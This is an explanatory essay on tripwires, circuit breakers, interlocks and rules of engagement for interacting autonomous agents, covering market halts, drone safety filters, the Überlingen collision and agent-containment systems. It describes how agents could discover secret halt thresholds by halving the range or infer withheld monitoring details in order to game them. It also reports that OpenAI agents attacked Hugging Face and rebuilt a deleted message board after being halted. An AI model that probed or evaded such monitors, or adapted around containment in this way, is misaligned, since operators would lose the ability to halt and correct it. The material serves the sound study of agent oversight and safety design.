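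*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can arise even among sensible traders. An earlier draft (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) sets out the mechanism. Two investors disagree about how fast a company's profits will grow. The optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy extra shares, which is safe enough while the optimist can sell them again if the news is bad. The optimist can't sell once the market closes, and a large enough fall in value would then make the loan impossible to repay, so the optimist must be out of debt by the close. Investors must still be willing to hold all the shares at the closing price without borrowing, so that price depends entirely on the pessimist's opinion, however little of the money the pessimist controls.

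The optimist expects this and starts to sell early. The share price is then lower and more volatile throughout the day than without a breaker, and the volatility grows as the threshold nears. Oddly, the effect is stronger when the pessimist is poorer, because the price then has further to fall from the average opinion to the pessimist's. The model has no panic, false rumours or faulty programs, so it isolates the harm a breaker does and leaves out most of the benefits, as the 2017 draft acknowledges.

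A designer who sets a circuit breaker's threshold from records that predate the breaker will underestimate how often it will trip. Those records will contain few falls of 7%, but the breaker itself makes such falls more frequent.

China's regulators may have learned this in January 2016. After a turbulent year, they introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index hit both limits, reaching the second seven minutes after trading restarted. On 7 January it hit both again, and the session lasted half an hour. The regulators suspended the rule that day.

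The American circuit breaker had tripped in much the same way in October 1997. A fall of 350 points in the Dow halted trading for 30 minutes, and 24 minutes after the restart the index reached the 550-point limit, which closed the market. In both countries the first halt left prices close to the level that would trigger a second, more drastic one, so anyone who wanted to sell that day had a reason to do it before then.

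These episodes fit the magnet effect, but bad news alone could have produced them. Stronger evidence comes from E-mini trading between 2013 and 2020, which Chen and colleagues used to test the model. Vereckey writes in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that as the market approached a threshold, prices swung more, large falls became more likely than large rises, and trading increased. However, whatever pushes a market down 6% may also cause the swings.

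Other studies found different results. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 short halts on two European exchanges and found that trading slowed as prices neared the limit. Prices even reversed slightly before halts caused by falling prices. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues) examined nine market-wide halts in six countries during March 2020 and found that prices moved faster as they neared the limit, but trading volume fell in most cases.

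The length of the halt may explain much of the difference. In the model, investors rush because closure would trap them until the end of the day. A trader who expects to wait a few minutes has much less reason to rush, and nobody would sell in a panic to avoid the E-mini's five-second halt. If that is right, how much agents rush as a threshold approaches depends on how much the halt harms them. If two states agreed to ground all drones for a month after the third close approach, each would have a reason to fly as much as possible after the second, but not if the grounding lasted only an hour.

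### Choosing a threshold, and whether to publish it

Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, told Vereckey that a threshold should reflect how much prices normally move. A 5% limit equals five ordinary days' movement in a market that typically moves 1% a day, but only two in a market that typically moves 2.5%. China had set a tighter limit than the United States even though its market was more volatile. In a crash simulated by Lee and colleagues, limits that stopped trading after a fall of 20% to 30% within about a minute calmed prices more than limits at 10% or 40%. The 10% limits interrupted trading needlessly, and the 40% limits came too late. These percentages would not transfer to a real market.

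Chen also doubts that price is the right thing to measure, and the events of 2010 and 2020 support this doubt. On 6 May 2010 the market stopped working, with almost no buyers left, but the market-wide breaker did not trip because the fall was slightly too small. In March 2020 the breaker, by then set at a 7% fall in the S&P 500, tripped four times in ten days. Chen found no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning then and suspects it would have managed without the halts. A tripwire that counted the remaining buyers might have fired in 2010 but not in 2020.

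The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded instead that the March 2020 halts had calmed the market without harming it. The group consisted of the exchanges that run the breaker and advisers from large trading and investment firms, so it was judging its own arrangements. A separate study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found some of both. Prices swung more just after each restart, but trading picked up, especially purchases of the hardest-hit shares. Whether those four trips were false depends on whether the breaker is meant to stop disorder or to give people a pause during bad news.

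There is little evidence that keeping a threshold secret helps, even though a threshold nobody knows cannot attract a rush. Clapham's sample included both published and unpublished limits, and neither produced a magnet effect. A program that can experiment can also discover a secret threshold. If a platform pauses any agent that sends more than a fixed number of messages a second, and that number is between 1 and 1,000, an agent can find it in ten attempts by halving the range each time. The threshold stays secret only if agents are deterred from testing it or the operator keeps changing it.

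Secrecy about what happens after a tripwire is triggered is worse. On 6 May the exchanges cancelled trades more than 60% away from a reference price, through a process traders found opaque. Several told the regulators' staff that such uncertainty made them less willing to buy in a falling market, which is when buyers are needed. Owners also cannot check whether an operator applies a hidden rule evenly. The best compromise is probably to publish the response, whom it halts and the terms of restart, and to withhold only the exact threshold, if anything.

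### When the response is retaliation

On 6 May, a falling price triggered opposite reactions. Many investors had left stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price drops to a chosen level. Each order acts as a tripwire, and the sale it triggers pushes the price down further and may set off the next order. The exchange had built Stop Logic to interrupt these cascades. Both mechanisms were triggered by the price, so whether they were dangerous or useful depended on the response.

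The same is true over the strait. If the drones have 30 encounters a day, the 10,000 in the earlier example take about 11 months, and a single sensor gives a false alarm about every three days. If the drones respond by turning away, they waste about nine flights a month, but if they open fire, they attack about nine harmless craft a month. With two independent sensors, the wrongful attacks fall to roughly one a year, which is still enough to start a war. In the loop, turning away sets one side's multiplier to zero for that round, while firing makes it as large as the weapons allow.

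Strategists nevertheless want some tripwires to trigger retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic argument in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He argued that the Berlin garrison was a deterrent because its soldiers could die in an attack, and their governments could hardly fail to respond. A deterrent tripwire works only if the opponent knows about it and believes that the response will follow. Its threshold is meant to keep opponents away, whereas the threshold for a market halt may draw prices towards it.

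Recent research casts doubt on whether small garrisons deter attacks. *The Truth About Tripwires* (Dan Reiter and Paul Poast, 2021) argues that a force too small to affect the fighting does little to deter, because an attacker can seize the territory quickly and leave the defender to decide whether a few deaths justify a large war. *The Tripwire Effect* (Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward, 2023) tested the link between deaths and public anger in survey experiments with Americans, and found that soldiers' deaths raised support for intervention less than the theory assumes. People may respond differently to a real attack than to an imaginary one, and governments can go to war without public pressure, but both studies weaken Schelling's argument that the deaths of a garrison would draw its country into war.

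Uncrewed craft make that step weaker still, because nobody dies when a drone is lost. The drone seizure of 2016 and the Black Sea collision of 2023 led to protests but no fighting. A state could try to restore the threat by programming its drones to retaliate without human approval. The threat would be believable because no official could call off the retaliation, but this would also prevent officials from stopping it after a false alarm.

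### Tiered breakers for agent economies

Markets in which AI agents trade with each other could be built with tripwires that halt activity. Tomašev and colleagues propose tripwires that react to several measurements, including sudden growth in the number of transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, and the rate at which agents create new tools. The responses range from raising the cost of transactions or limiting how often particular fast-moving agents can act to pausing all non-essential activity in the market. A halt triggers analysis of the anomaly, and full activity resumes only after somebody has classified it and, if necessary, contained it.

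Unlike an outright halt, the mild tiers give a supervisor time to react while business continues. At one round a second, a supervisor who needs ten minutes to react could tolerate a loop gain of only about 1.0012. A limit of one round a minute raises that to about 1.07. A charge on each transaction lowers the loop gain itself, provided that the agents respond to cost. Like mandatory delays, both measures slow down well-behaved agents too, so the false-trip arithmetic still applies, but each false trip does less harm.

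Halting an agent is harder than halting a stock market because the agent may have handed parts of its task to others. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the operator to keep track of every delegated process, so that stopping one agent also stops the work it started elsewhere. They also call for a safe way to resume if the halt proves unwarranted. A local limit can also push activity elsewhere, as when the New York exchange's slow mode sent orders to its competitors. A single marketplace can guard against this only within its own systems, and a proposed circuit breaker for the battlefield has the same limitation.

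Using the number of transactions as a trigger could create a magnet effect, because agents that expect a full pause will hurry to finish their deals and so push the count closer to the threshold. The measurements might also fail together. On a busy day, transactions and resource use would both rise for the same harmless reason, and an operator who treated them as independent would read too much into their agreement. Tomašev and colleagues' whole layered scheme depends on failures being largely uncorrelated. They would also withhold details of the monitoring from all agents to prevent gaming, but agents that can experiment might work out those details.

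All of this is still a proposal. Tomašev and colleagues set no thresholds for the breakers and call for prototypes, beginning with narrow uses that people can control. Stock exchanges have tested their breakers much more thoroughly, in real crashes and in rehearsals. American exchanges' data systems run simulated market-wide halts four times a year, according to the MWCB Working Group, and a 2022 rule filed with the SEC requires exchanges to take part in every industry-wide test and to report on each real halt. The rehearsals check that computers receive the order to stop and can restart. They cannot show whether traders would rush to trade before a halt, because everyone knows the crash is fake. Lee and colleagues' simulated crash comes closer to an agent economy, because programs did all the trading. But those programs followed fixed rules and could not learn where a threshold lay or rush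 to trade before it was reached.

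## Interlocks that block an action until it is safe

A tripwire halts an agent only after it has acted, when the other side may already have responded. An interlock blocks the action beforehand, so the other side has nothing to respond to. But it will sometimes block a justified action, and the owner has to accept this in advance.

### Four patterns

Mutual exclusion lets only one agent at a time use a shared space. In railway signalling, once a signaller has set a route through a junction for one train, the equipment holds every conflicting signal at red until that train has cleared the junction, so even a careless signaller cannot send a second train across its path. Two states could similarly divide a strait into squares and admit one drone at a time to each. Both states would have to trust whoever ran the system that controlled entry.

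Two-key consent blocks an action unless two parties agree to it. In the control centres for America's Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Those officers serve the same country, but rival states could also hold a key each, for example to a gate that lets armed drones into the disputed part of the strait. Either state could then keep the gate shut indefinitely.

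A mandatory delay puts a fixed wait between a decision and its effect. Some bank safes open only several minutes after someone enters the right code, which makes a robbery slower and riskier. Between agents, a delay lengthens each round of the loop. The two booksellers' prices doubled in just under three rounds. If a supervisor could tolerate one doubling and needed ten minutes to step in, each round would have had to last about three and a half minutes. A delay helps even if only one side has it, as long as the other side escalates only in response. However, the same delay also slows an agent's response to a real attack.

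Enforced separation keeps agents too far apart to provoke each other. The usual method is a geofence, a boundary that a vehicle's software stops it from crossing. The first drone over the strait approaches any unknown aircraft within five kilometres. If each state had fenced its drones three kilometres back from an agreed line, the two sides' drones would have stayed at least six kilometres apart and the encounter would never have started. But states that dispute a strait may not agree on a line, and a geofence depends on an accurate reading of the vehicle's position.

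### A filter between the agent and its motors

A software filter can serve as an interlock between an agent's program and its actuators, the motors and switches that carry out its actions. The program sends the filter a proposed action many times a second. The filter passes safe actions through unchanged and replaces each unsafe one with the closest safe alternative. It needs a model of how the agent moves, but not of how the program makes decisions.

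Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, worked out such a filter for robots with different abilities. Let d be the distance between two vehicles, v the speed at which they are closing, D the smallest distance allowed, and a₁ and a₂ the hardest each can brake. If both brake fully, they can stop closing in time as long as v is no more than √(2(a₁ + a₂)(d − D)). The safety margin h is the gap between that limit and their actual closing speed:

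h = √(2(a₁ + a₂)(d − D)) − v

The vehicles are safe while h is zero or more. To keep it there, the filter permits only accelerations that satisfy the control barrier condition:

dh/dt ≥ −γh³

Here γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The smaller the margin h, the more slowly the condition allows it to shrink. At zero it may not shrink at all, so h can never become negative if it starts positive. A higher γ allows a faster approach to the limit before the filter intervenes. Among the accelerations that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one with the smallest squared difference from the acceleration the program proposed.

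Suppose two drones fly straight at each other, closing at 40 metres per second, and must stay 50 metres apart. One can brake at 6 metres per second squared and the other at only 2. When they are 200 metres apart, the highest closing speed from which they can still stop in time is 49 metres per second, 9 more than their current speed. At 150 metres this limit falls to 40, so both drones must brake as hard as they can, for a combined 8 metres per second squared.

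Each drone runs its own filter, so each has to know how much of the braking to supply. An equal split would require 4 from each, which is more than the slower-braking drone can deliver. One of Wang and colleagues' schemes divides the braking in proportion to each drone's braking limit, so the nimble drone supplies three quarters of it, and the drones stop closing exactly 50 metres apart. Each drone must know the other's limit for this to work. Another of their schemes is for robots that have to estimate that limit from what they observe. It suits rivals better, because under the first scheme an owner who overstated its drone's limit would cause the other drone to brake too late.

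Wang and colleagues tested their filter in simulation and on four real robots, one of them a different model from the rest. *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* (2016) describes a shared laboratory that uses the same idea when outside researchers run experiments on its robots remotely. The laboratory passes every user's commands through barrier filters that change them as little as possible, so it does not have to inspect each program for collisions first. This is about the best situation a neutral party could hope for, because the laboratory owns all the robots. When the vehicles have different owners, the mathematical guarantee lasts only as long as every owner keeps the filters on.

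### What a monitor cannot enforce

The filter prevents a collision. The drones' owners might also want to ensure that something happens, such as a withdrawal, but an interlock cannot enforce this. *Enforceable Security Policies*, a 2000 paper by the computer scientist Fred Schneider, identified this limit for any monitor that watches a program step by step and stops it when its next step would break a rule. Because the monitor has no information about future steps, it can enforce only rules that a program breaks at a definite moment, after which nothing could repair the breach. Computer scientists call these rules safety properties. Each requires that some bad thing never happen, such as a program sending a message after it has read a certain file.

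Schneider contrasts this with a customer who pays for a service. Once the money has arrived, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver. A seller who takes the payment and does nothing has never definitely broken the rule, because delivery might still come later.

A monitor can enforce a mandatory delay but not a deadline. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) gives a general test for enforceability, based on separating actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. The rule "no login for three time units after a failure" is enforceable because the monitor can refuse logins while it counts. If a seller must instead "deliver within three time units of a request", the breach happens when time runs out, and the monitor would have to stop the clock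 to prevent it.

An interlock also cannot enforce a promise such as "The other side will stand down by noon," even if two states write it into an agreement and call it enforced. A monitor can report at noon that the other side's drones are still over the strait, but an interlock can only block actions, so it cannot bring the drones home.

An interlock can still limit the harm from a broken promise. Suppose each state has ten drones over the strait and fears being outnumbered if it leaves first. They could take turns withdrawing one drone at a time, with control systems that block each state's next recall until the other state's drone has landed. The state that starts is then never outnumbered by more than one drone. Either state can stop at any point, so the withdrawal may not finish.

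Basin and colleagues note that other researchers have designed monitors that can insert actions as well as block them. A monitor with the power to land both states' drones could enforce the withdrawal directly. Rivals are unlikely to give each other that power, but they might delegate it to a mediator that acts for both.

Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor sees every relevant action and that the agent cannot tamper with it. Both conditions are hard to meet. A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the rule has to cover them all. An interlock on a drone's jammer does not stop the drone from blinding another drone's camera with a laser. However, two monitors that check the same action will together block whatever either one would block alone, so rivals who share a gate could each install their own without having to trust the other's.

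### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners gives each aircraft part of the task of avoiding a collision, even when the aircraft have different owners. It first warns both crews of nearby traffic. If the danger grows, the computers on the two aircraft give complementary instructions, one to climb and the other to descend. The pilots fly the manoeuvre and can disobey, so TCAS is not quite an interlock. It works as one only if they treat its instruction as the only permitted move.

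On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing cargo aircraft and a Russian Tupolev airliner were flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, controlled from Zurich. The controller noticed the conflict late and ordered the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds after the order began, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) reconstructs what followed.

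| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Flying level | Controller starts ordering a descent |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: descend. The crew obeys | TCAS: climb. The crew starts to descend |
| 21:35:03 | Descending | Controller repeats the order and the crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS: descend faster | Descending |
| 21:35:19 | Crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller misses the call | Descending |
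| 21:35:24 | Descending faster | TCAS: climb faster. The crew keeps descending |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. TCAS could have reversed its instructions only if several conditions held, including that the aircraft had already crossed in altitude by more than 100 feet. Because both were descending, the conditions were never met. The designers had set them to prevent frequent reversals, which would have undermined pilots' trust in the system.

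The guidance available to the Tupolev crew partly explains their actions. Their flight manual described correctly following controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. The rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body for aviation, left pilots free to use their best judgement, and the one clear warning against manoeuvring contrary to TCAS was in a volume of mainly technical specifications. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights. The Boeing's operator, by contrast, had based its training on an American circular that plainly instructed pilots to follow TCAS.

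Putting the controller first or putting TCAS first would probably have saved both aircraft, if both crews had followed the same rule. According to the BFU, the controller's order would have averted the collision had TCAS not intervened. If both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended. Instead, one crew put the controller first and the other put TCAS first, and the aircraft collided. With about half a minute left, there was no time to negotiate a common rule, so the two sides needed to agree on one beforehand.

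There was still a good reason to choose TCAS, which was coordinating both aircraft from second to second. The controller did not know what instructions TCAS had given and could not have seen the Boeing's descent on the radar screen until 20 seconds before the collision. In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey TCAS whatever a controller says before, during or after a TCAS instruction. It later recommended that aircraft send TCAS instructions to controllers automatically. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol gives TCAS precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground.

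Precedence was only one of the causes. The controller was working alone at two stations while a colleague rested, and technicians had switched off a display that would have shown the conflict two and a half minutes ahead. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict coming but could not reach Zurich by telephone. If any of these safeguards had worked, the contradiction between the rules might have gone unnoticed for years.

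Even when the rules are clear, pilots can react badly. AVweb's *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*, a 2026 article that promotes a complementary cockpit display, credits TCAS with preventing a collision over Atlanta that summer. It also cites a study in which nearly half of pilots responded to TCAS weakly or incorrectly. Pilots have about five seconds to react. Autonomous aircraft would respond faster and more consistently, but they would follow whichever instruction their code ranked first. If two owners had ranked the instructions differently, their aircraft would repeat the Überlingen collision, with no copilot to question the descent.

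### Containing one faulty agent while the rest keep working

Language-model agents need a different kind of interlock because bad information spreads between them. If one agent produces a false schedule or a corrupted file, others may read it and start to act on it before anyone notices. Stopping only the first agent then lets the others keep acting on the error, while stopping all of them discards work that the error didn't affect.

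*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system meant to take a middle course between the two. Every computer in a network has a gatekeeper program. Agents hold no passwords or device controls, so each message and each outside action has to pass through the gatekeeper, which also records what every agent has read. When an alert flags a faulty output, Airlock uses these records to find all the work that has drawn on it. Full quarantine, the simpler mode, pauses all of that work. The selective mode calculates the least disruptive set of permissions to withdraw so that the fault can no longer reach any protected action, such as switching a device or posting an announcement.

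The selective mode has to work while the agents are still running. When its first restrictions may come too late, Airlock freezes more than it needs to. It releases the unneeded holds only after every computer involved has confirmed its restrictions and sent in its records. In the main tests, confirmation took a median of 0.18 seconds.

Zhan and colleagues ran their system 1,832 times on a small network, 161 times in a real smart home and about 24,000 times in simulation. In the network runs, they compared it with the built-in controls of A2A, a Google protocol for communication between agents, and LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. They counted a run as clean if no action based on the faulty output went through after the alert.

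| Control | Clean runs | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, stop the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, stop everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, go back to an earlier state and rerun | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, selective mode | 42 of 42 | 100% |

The difference between Airlock's two modes in this comparison was small enough to be due to chance. When the fault spread at the fastest rate tested, full quarantine kept 54% of the healthy work and the selective mode kept all of it.

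In the smart home, language-model agents prepared meeting rooms from a shared calendar in which the researchers had corrupted a booking. Every model that read the false booking accepted it as true. With Airlock running, no wrong lamp command or announcement went through after the alert. When the root planner had read the false booking, full quarantine also stopped the assistant from answering users' questions, while the selective mode let it answer five out of six correctly.

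The selective mode did worse in another test, in which the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had begun work. It protected the lamps and let the assistant keep replying to users, but the bad schedule was already in the assistant's memory and none of its answers were correct. Zhan and colleagues had classed replies to users as unprotected, so by their measure the wrong answers did not count as harm and the test was a success.

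Airlock can also stop a fault from spreading but relies mostly on other tools to detect it, although it did catch agents that exceeded their permissions or time limits in 35 of 36 dedicated tests. It performed poorly at scale. With 63 gatekeepers reporting to one coordinator, the records arrived up to a minute and a half late and only one run in 22 was clean, but Airlock never wrongly reported in those runs that it had contained the fault.

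Zhan and colleagues use as their opening example the OpenAI agents that attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents had turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the store, but within two days newly started agents had built another board, which about 1,200 of them used. It is doubtful that Airlock would have contained them. Its guarantees cover agents that do not adapt to get around it, and rebuilding a deleted board comes close to that kind of adaptation. Airlock's gatekeepers must also run on every computer involved, so it suits a single organisation or a platform that can require them for entry.

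### Deadlock and exposure

An interlock that blocks everything would satisfy every rule that Schneider's monitors can enforce. A common form of this problem is deadlock, in which each agent waits for another to move first. When two robots meet in a corridor, the closest safe action for both may be to stand still indefinitely. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) cites some of the methods researchers have developed to prevent deadlock.

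A simple way for two robots to break a deadlock is to back off at random. If each backs off with a probability of one half in every round, there is a one-in-two chance each round that exactly one gives way, and the chance that they are still stuck after ten rounds is about one in a thousand. This works for robots that only need to get past each other. Two states' drones may each have orders not to give way, in which case they won't be programmed to back off at random.

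A safe state can also be much safer for one side than for the other. Suppose every drone over the strait has to freeze when two come too close. A state that has just moved four drones into the disputed half would welcome a freeze, because it would lock in the gain. Returning all the drones to their positions an hour earlier would be fairer, but only if both sides accept the same record of those positions. Stopping both cyber agents in SIPRI's scenario would also be unequal, because the attacker would lose some time while the defender's network would be exposed to other attackers.

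### One-sided interlocks and provoked stops

The drones that stay 50 metres apart when both brake from 150 metres will come closer if only one owner has fitted a filter. If only the nimble drone brakes from that distance and the other holds a steady speed, they come within 17 metres of each other. If only the sluggish one brakes, they collide at about 32 metres a second. An owner who does not trust the other side can plan to brake alone, but must start earlier, at 183 metres for the nimble drone or 450 metres for the sluggish one. Even these distances are too short if the other drone speeds up.

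An opponent can exploit such caution by flying towards a drone that always gives way. The opponent may not need to be there, since a false signal can be enough. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) describes airliners near war zones whose systems warn of terrain and tell the crew to pull up when the aircraft is at a safe height. Fake satellite-navigation signals cause these warnings, and they are easy to produce because the real signals are weak. Interference with satellite navigation affects about 900 flights a day. The false terrain warnings are probably a side effect of jamming aimed at military targets, but someone could use the same method to trigger a drone's interlocks deliberately. A geofence is especially vulnerable because the drone needs its correct position to tell whether it is inside the boundary.

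Forged messages can cause stops, just as false positions can. The US Government Accountability Office warns in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) that an attacker could send fraudulent cancellations of flight clearances over the text systems that pilots and controllers use. Authentication would prevent a stranger from forging these messages, but it wouldn't prevent a rival from provoking a genuine stop by flying too close. A rival would have less reason to do this if every stop also grounded the drone that caused it, but both drones would need an interlock.

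The owner's response to these stops may do the lasting damage. Hunt reports that pilots sometimes silence the terrain alarm, and the president of the international pilots' federation fears that crews will stop trusting it. A state whose drones kept turning back for no reason would also be tempted to disable the interlock. If it did so, the rival's next close approach would meet an armed drone with no working interlock.

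## Rules of engagement and rules of encounter

An armed drone still has its rules of engagement after its owner disables its interlock, and those rules cover more than gunfire. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais et al., 2022) quotes American training material that extends them to "actions which might be construed as provocative". The fast approach that the second drone over the strait treated as a threat was such an action.

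Most rules of engagement depend on a few terms. A hostile act is an attack or another use of force. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, and it matters because armed forces generally claim the right to defend themselves before they are attacked. A proportionate response uses no more force than the threat requires. The rules also specify who may authorise each kind of force. Only some of this is easy to turn into code.

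| Element | What a program can check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile act | A missile launch, a collision, damage to the drone | Whether interference was aimed at the drone or at something else |
| Hostile intent | Speed, heading, radar emissions | What the other side will do next |
| Proportionate response | The likely damage from each weapon | How much damage the threat justifies |
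| Authorisation | A signed message from a named officer | Whether the officer understood the situation |

### One rule in machine-readable form

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at Georgia Tech built a prototype, called an ethical governor, that applies such rules automatically. Like the filter that keeps two vehicles apart, it sits between a drone's control program and its actuators, but it tests proposed attacks instead of movements. The team wrote each rule as a prohibition or an obligation, with a description for humans and a logical formula for the machine. The governor permits an attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation requires it. It then searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would do the least collateral damage, and blocks the attack if even that damage is out of proportion to the target's importance.

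In one simulated test, the drone found enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because the designers had marked the cemetery as a cultural landmark, and one prohibition covered any identified target near such a landmark. In another test, the drone found a convoy between a hospital and a block of flats. The governor selected a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in a nearby taxi. This risk was within the limits set by a table of how much collateral damage each level of military necessity allowed. The designers had made up the table's values for the demonstration. A program can apply such a table consistently, but a person still has to decide how many bystanders may be killed to destroy a convoy.

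A rule for the strait could take the same form:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Rules of engagement for the strait patrol |
| Status | Active |
| Description | Do not jam a craft that has shown neither a hostile act nor hostile intent |
| Formula | JammingProposed AND NOT (HostileAct OR HostileIntent) |

The drone can recognise most hostile acts, such as a missile launch. No sensor detects hostile intent, so the programmer has to define it in terms of something measurable. Suppose the definition is "fast approach OR targeting radar on". In the original encounter, the first drone approached fast and the second switched on its radar. Each would have counted as showing hostile intent, so the rule would have allowed both to jam.

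Changing OR to AND would have prevented this, since neither drone did both things. But the rule would then protect an attacker that approached fast with its radar off until the last moment. Adding more conditions does not remove the difficulty, because each program is trying to predict a decision that depends partly on its own. The second drone may fire because it predicts that the first is about to, and the reverse is also true.

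The ethical governor also requires the drone to be sufficiently certain of what it is looking at, and the effect of this rule depends on which probability the programmer compares with the threshold. The single sensor in the earlier example was right 99% of the time, but only 9% of the craft it reported as hostile were hostile. A 95% threshold would permit an attack if compared with the first figure and forbid it if compared with the second. Even if two independent sensors both reported a craft as hostile, the probability that it was hostile would be only 91%.

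A rival can also find out where the thresholds are. CNAS notes that a state may provoke an uncrewed craft on purpose to observe its reaction, and calls the result "stimulative intelligence". Once a rival knows, for example, that a drone jams anything within five kilometres that has its radar on, the rival can stay just outside that range or enter it when it chooses.

### Proofs, decoys and human confirmation

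Brutzman and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School put whole missions, not just single attacks, into machine-readable form. They write a mission as a chart of goals, and each goal ends when the vehicle succeeds, fails for good, or recognises that carrying on would break a constraint. On a patrol over the strait, the goal "identify the unknown aircraft" might lead to "follow it" after success, "return to base" after failure, and "back off and call shore" if carrying on would break a constraint. Software can then check before launch that the vehicle can do its tasks and that no path through the chart breaks a constraint.

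This check depends on an entry stating that the vehicle can recognise an imminent breach of each constraint. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this ability and do not supply it. A proof that the drone will never jam without hostile intent therefore holds only if the drone can recognise hostile intent. The proof can still reveal contradictory orders and missing exits before launch, but it cannot show whether the drone will interpret the other side's intent correctly.

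An enemy can exploit that weakness. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) devised four naval missions of increasing difficulty. In the hardest, an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's electronic signature. If a swarm of robots reacts immediately, it attacks a friendly or neutral ship, which is a war crime. In a second version, the rules require a human to confirm whether the ship is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown, and to authorise any lethal force, which prevents the automatic counterattack.

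The missions are scenarios, not trials at sea, and the better outcome assumes that the human recognizes the decoy. An officer who sees only the same false signature might confirm the mistake. The requirement helps when the officer has other information, such as the hospital ship's filed route, and time to consult it. It also depends on a working link. The digital signatures that the study proposes can show that an order is genuine, but they cannot get it through jamming.

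### Rules shared with the other side

The other side can make its intent easier to read. Suppose hostile craft switch on their targeting radar in 99% of encounters and harmless ones in 1%, out of nervousness or for practice. With 10 hostile encounters in 10,000, about 91% of the radar alarms are false, as with the single sensor. If both states agreed that peaceful craft would keep their targeting radar off, and harmless use fell to one encounter in 10,000, the false share would drop to about 9%, the same reduction a second independent sensor would give. The agreement would not reveal an attacker that kept its radar off, and it would help only as long as peaceful craft complied.

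Navies have already developed rules of encounter for crewed ships. American and Soviet vessels shadowed each other closely in the 1960s, and in May 1967 Soviet warships scraped the American destroyer *Walker* on two successive days. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement. Ships of both navies must keep well clear of each other, and a ship that is following another must not endanger it. Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, launch objects towards them or shine searchlights at their bridges. The navies also agreed to meet every year to review how the agreement was working.

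The agreement prescribes no minimum distance, so a captain judges what "well clear" means from the weather, the traffic and how both ships handle. A program needs a number or a formula, such as the one that determines when two drones brake.

The international collision regulations, also from 1972, are easier to code. When two powered vessels meet head-on, both turn to starboard. When they cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side gives way. Each ship can therefore predict what the other will do without communicating. But the regulations also require every vessel to keep a lookout by sight and hearing. Breaking Defense points out that existing agreements either require precautions that an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as posting lookouts around the clock, or do not cover such vessels.

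The 2014 Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, the voluntary code that 21 countries agreed, adds standard signals and radio phrases. It also asks captains not to point fire-control radar at the ships and aircraft they meet, which is roughly what the second drone did. Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer who worked on the CNAS study, went through these texts and the American agreements with China to see how they apply to uncrewed craft. The gaps that Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, and Breaking Defense describe are considerable:

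| Agreement | Who follows it | Gap for uncrewed craft |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | United States and Russia | No protection for an uncrewed aircraft |
| Collision regulations, 1972 | Almost all shipping | Lookouts, the master's duties and many signals presume a crew |
| Memorandum on air and sea encounters, 2014, with a 2015 supplement | United States and China | Seems to exclude uncrewed warships; bans lasers aimed at people but not the blinding of sensors or jamming of control links |
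| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 | Navies of the western Pacific and others | Does not count uncrewed vessels as warships; offers no way to communicate with them |

Under the 2014 memorandum, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent, either. A similar clause would have protected the underwater drone that China's navy seized in 2016 only if the drone counts as a vessel.

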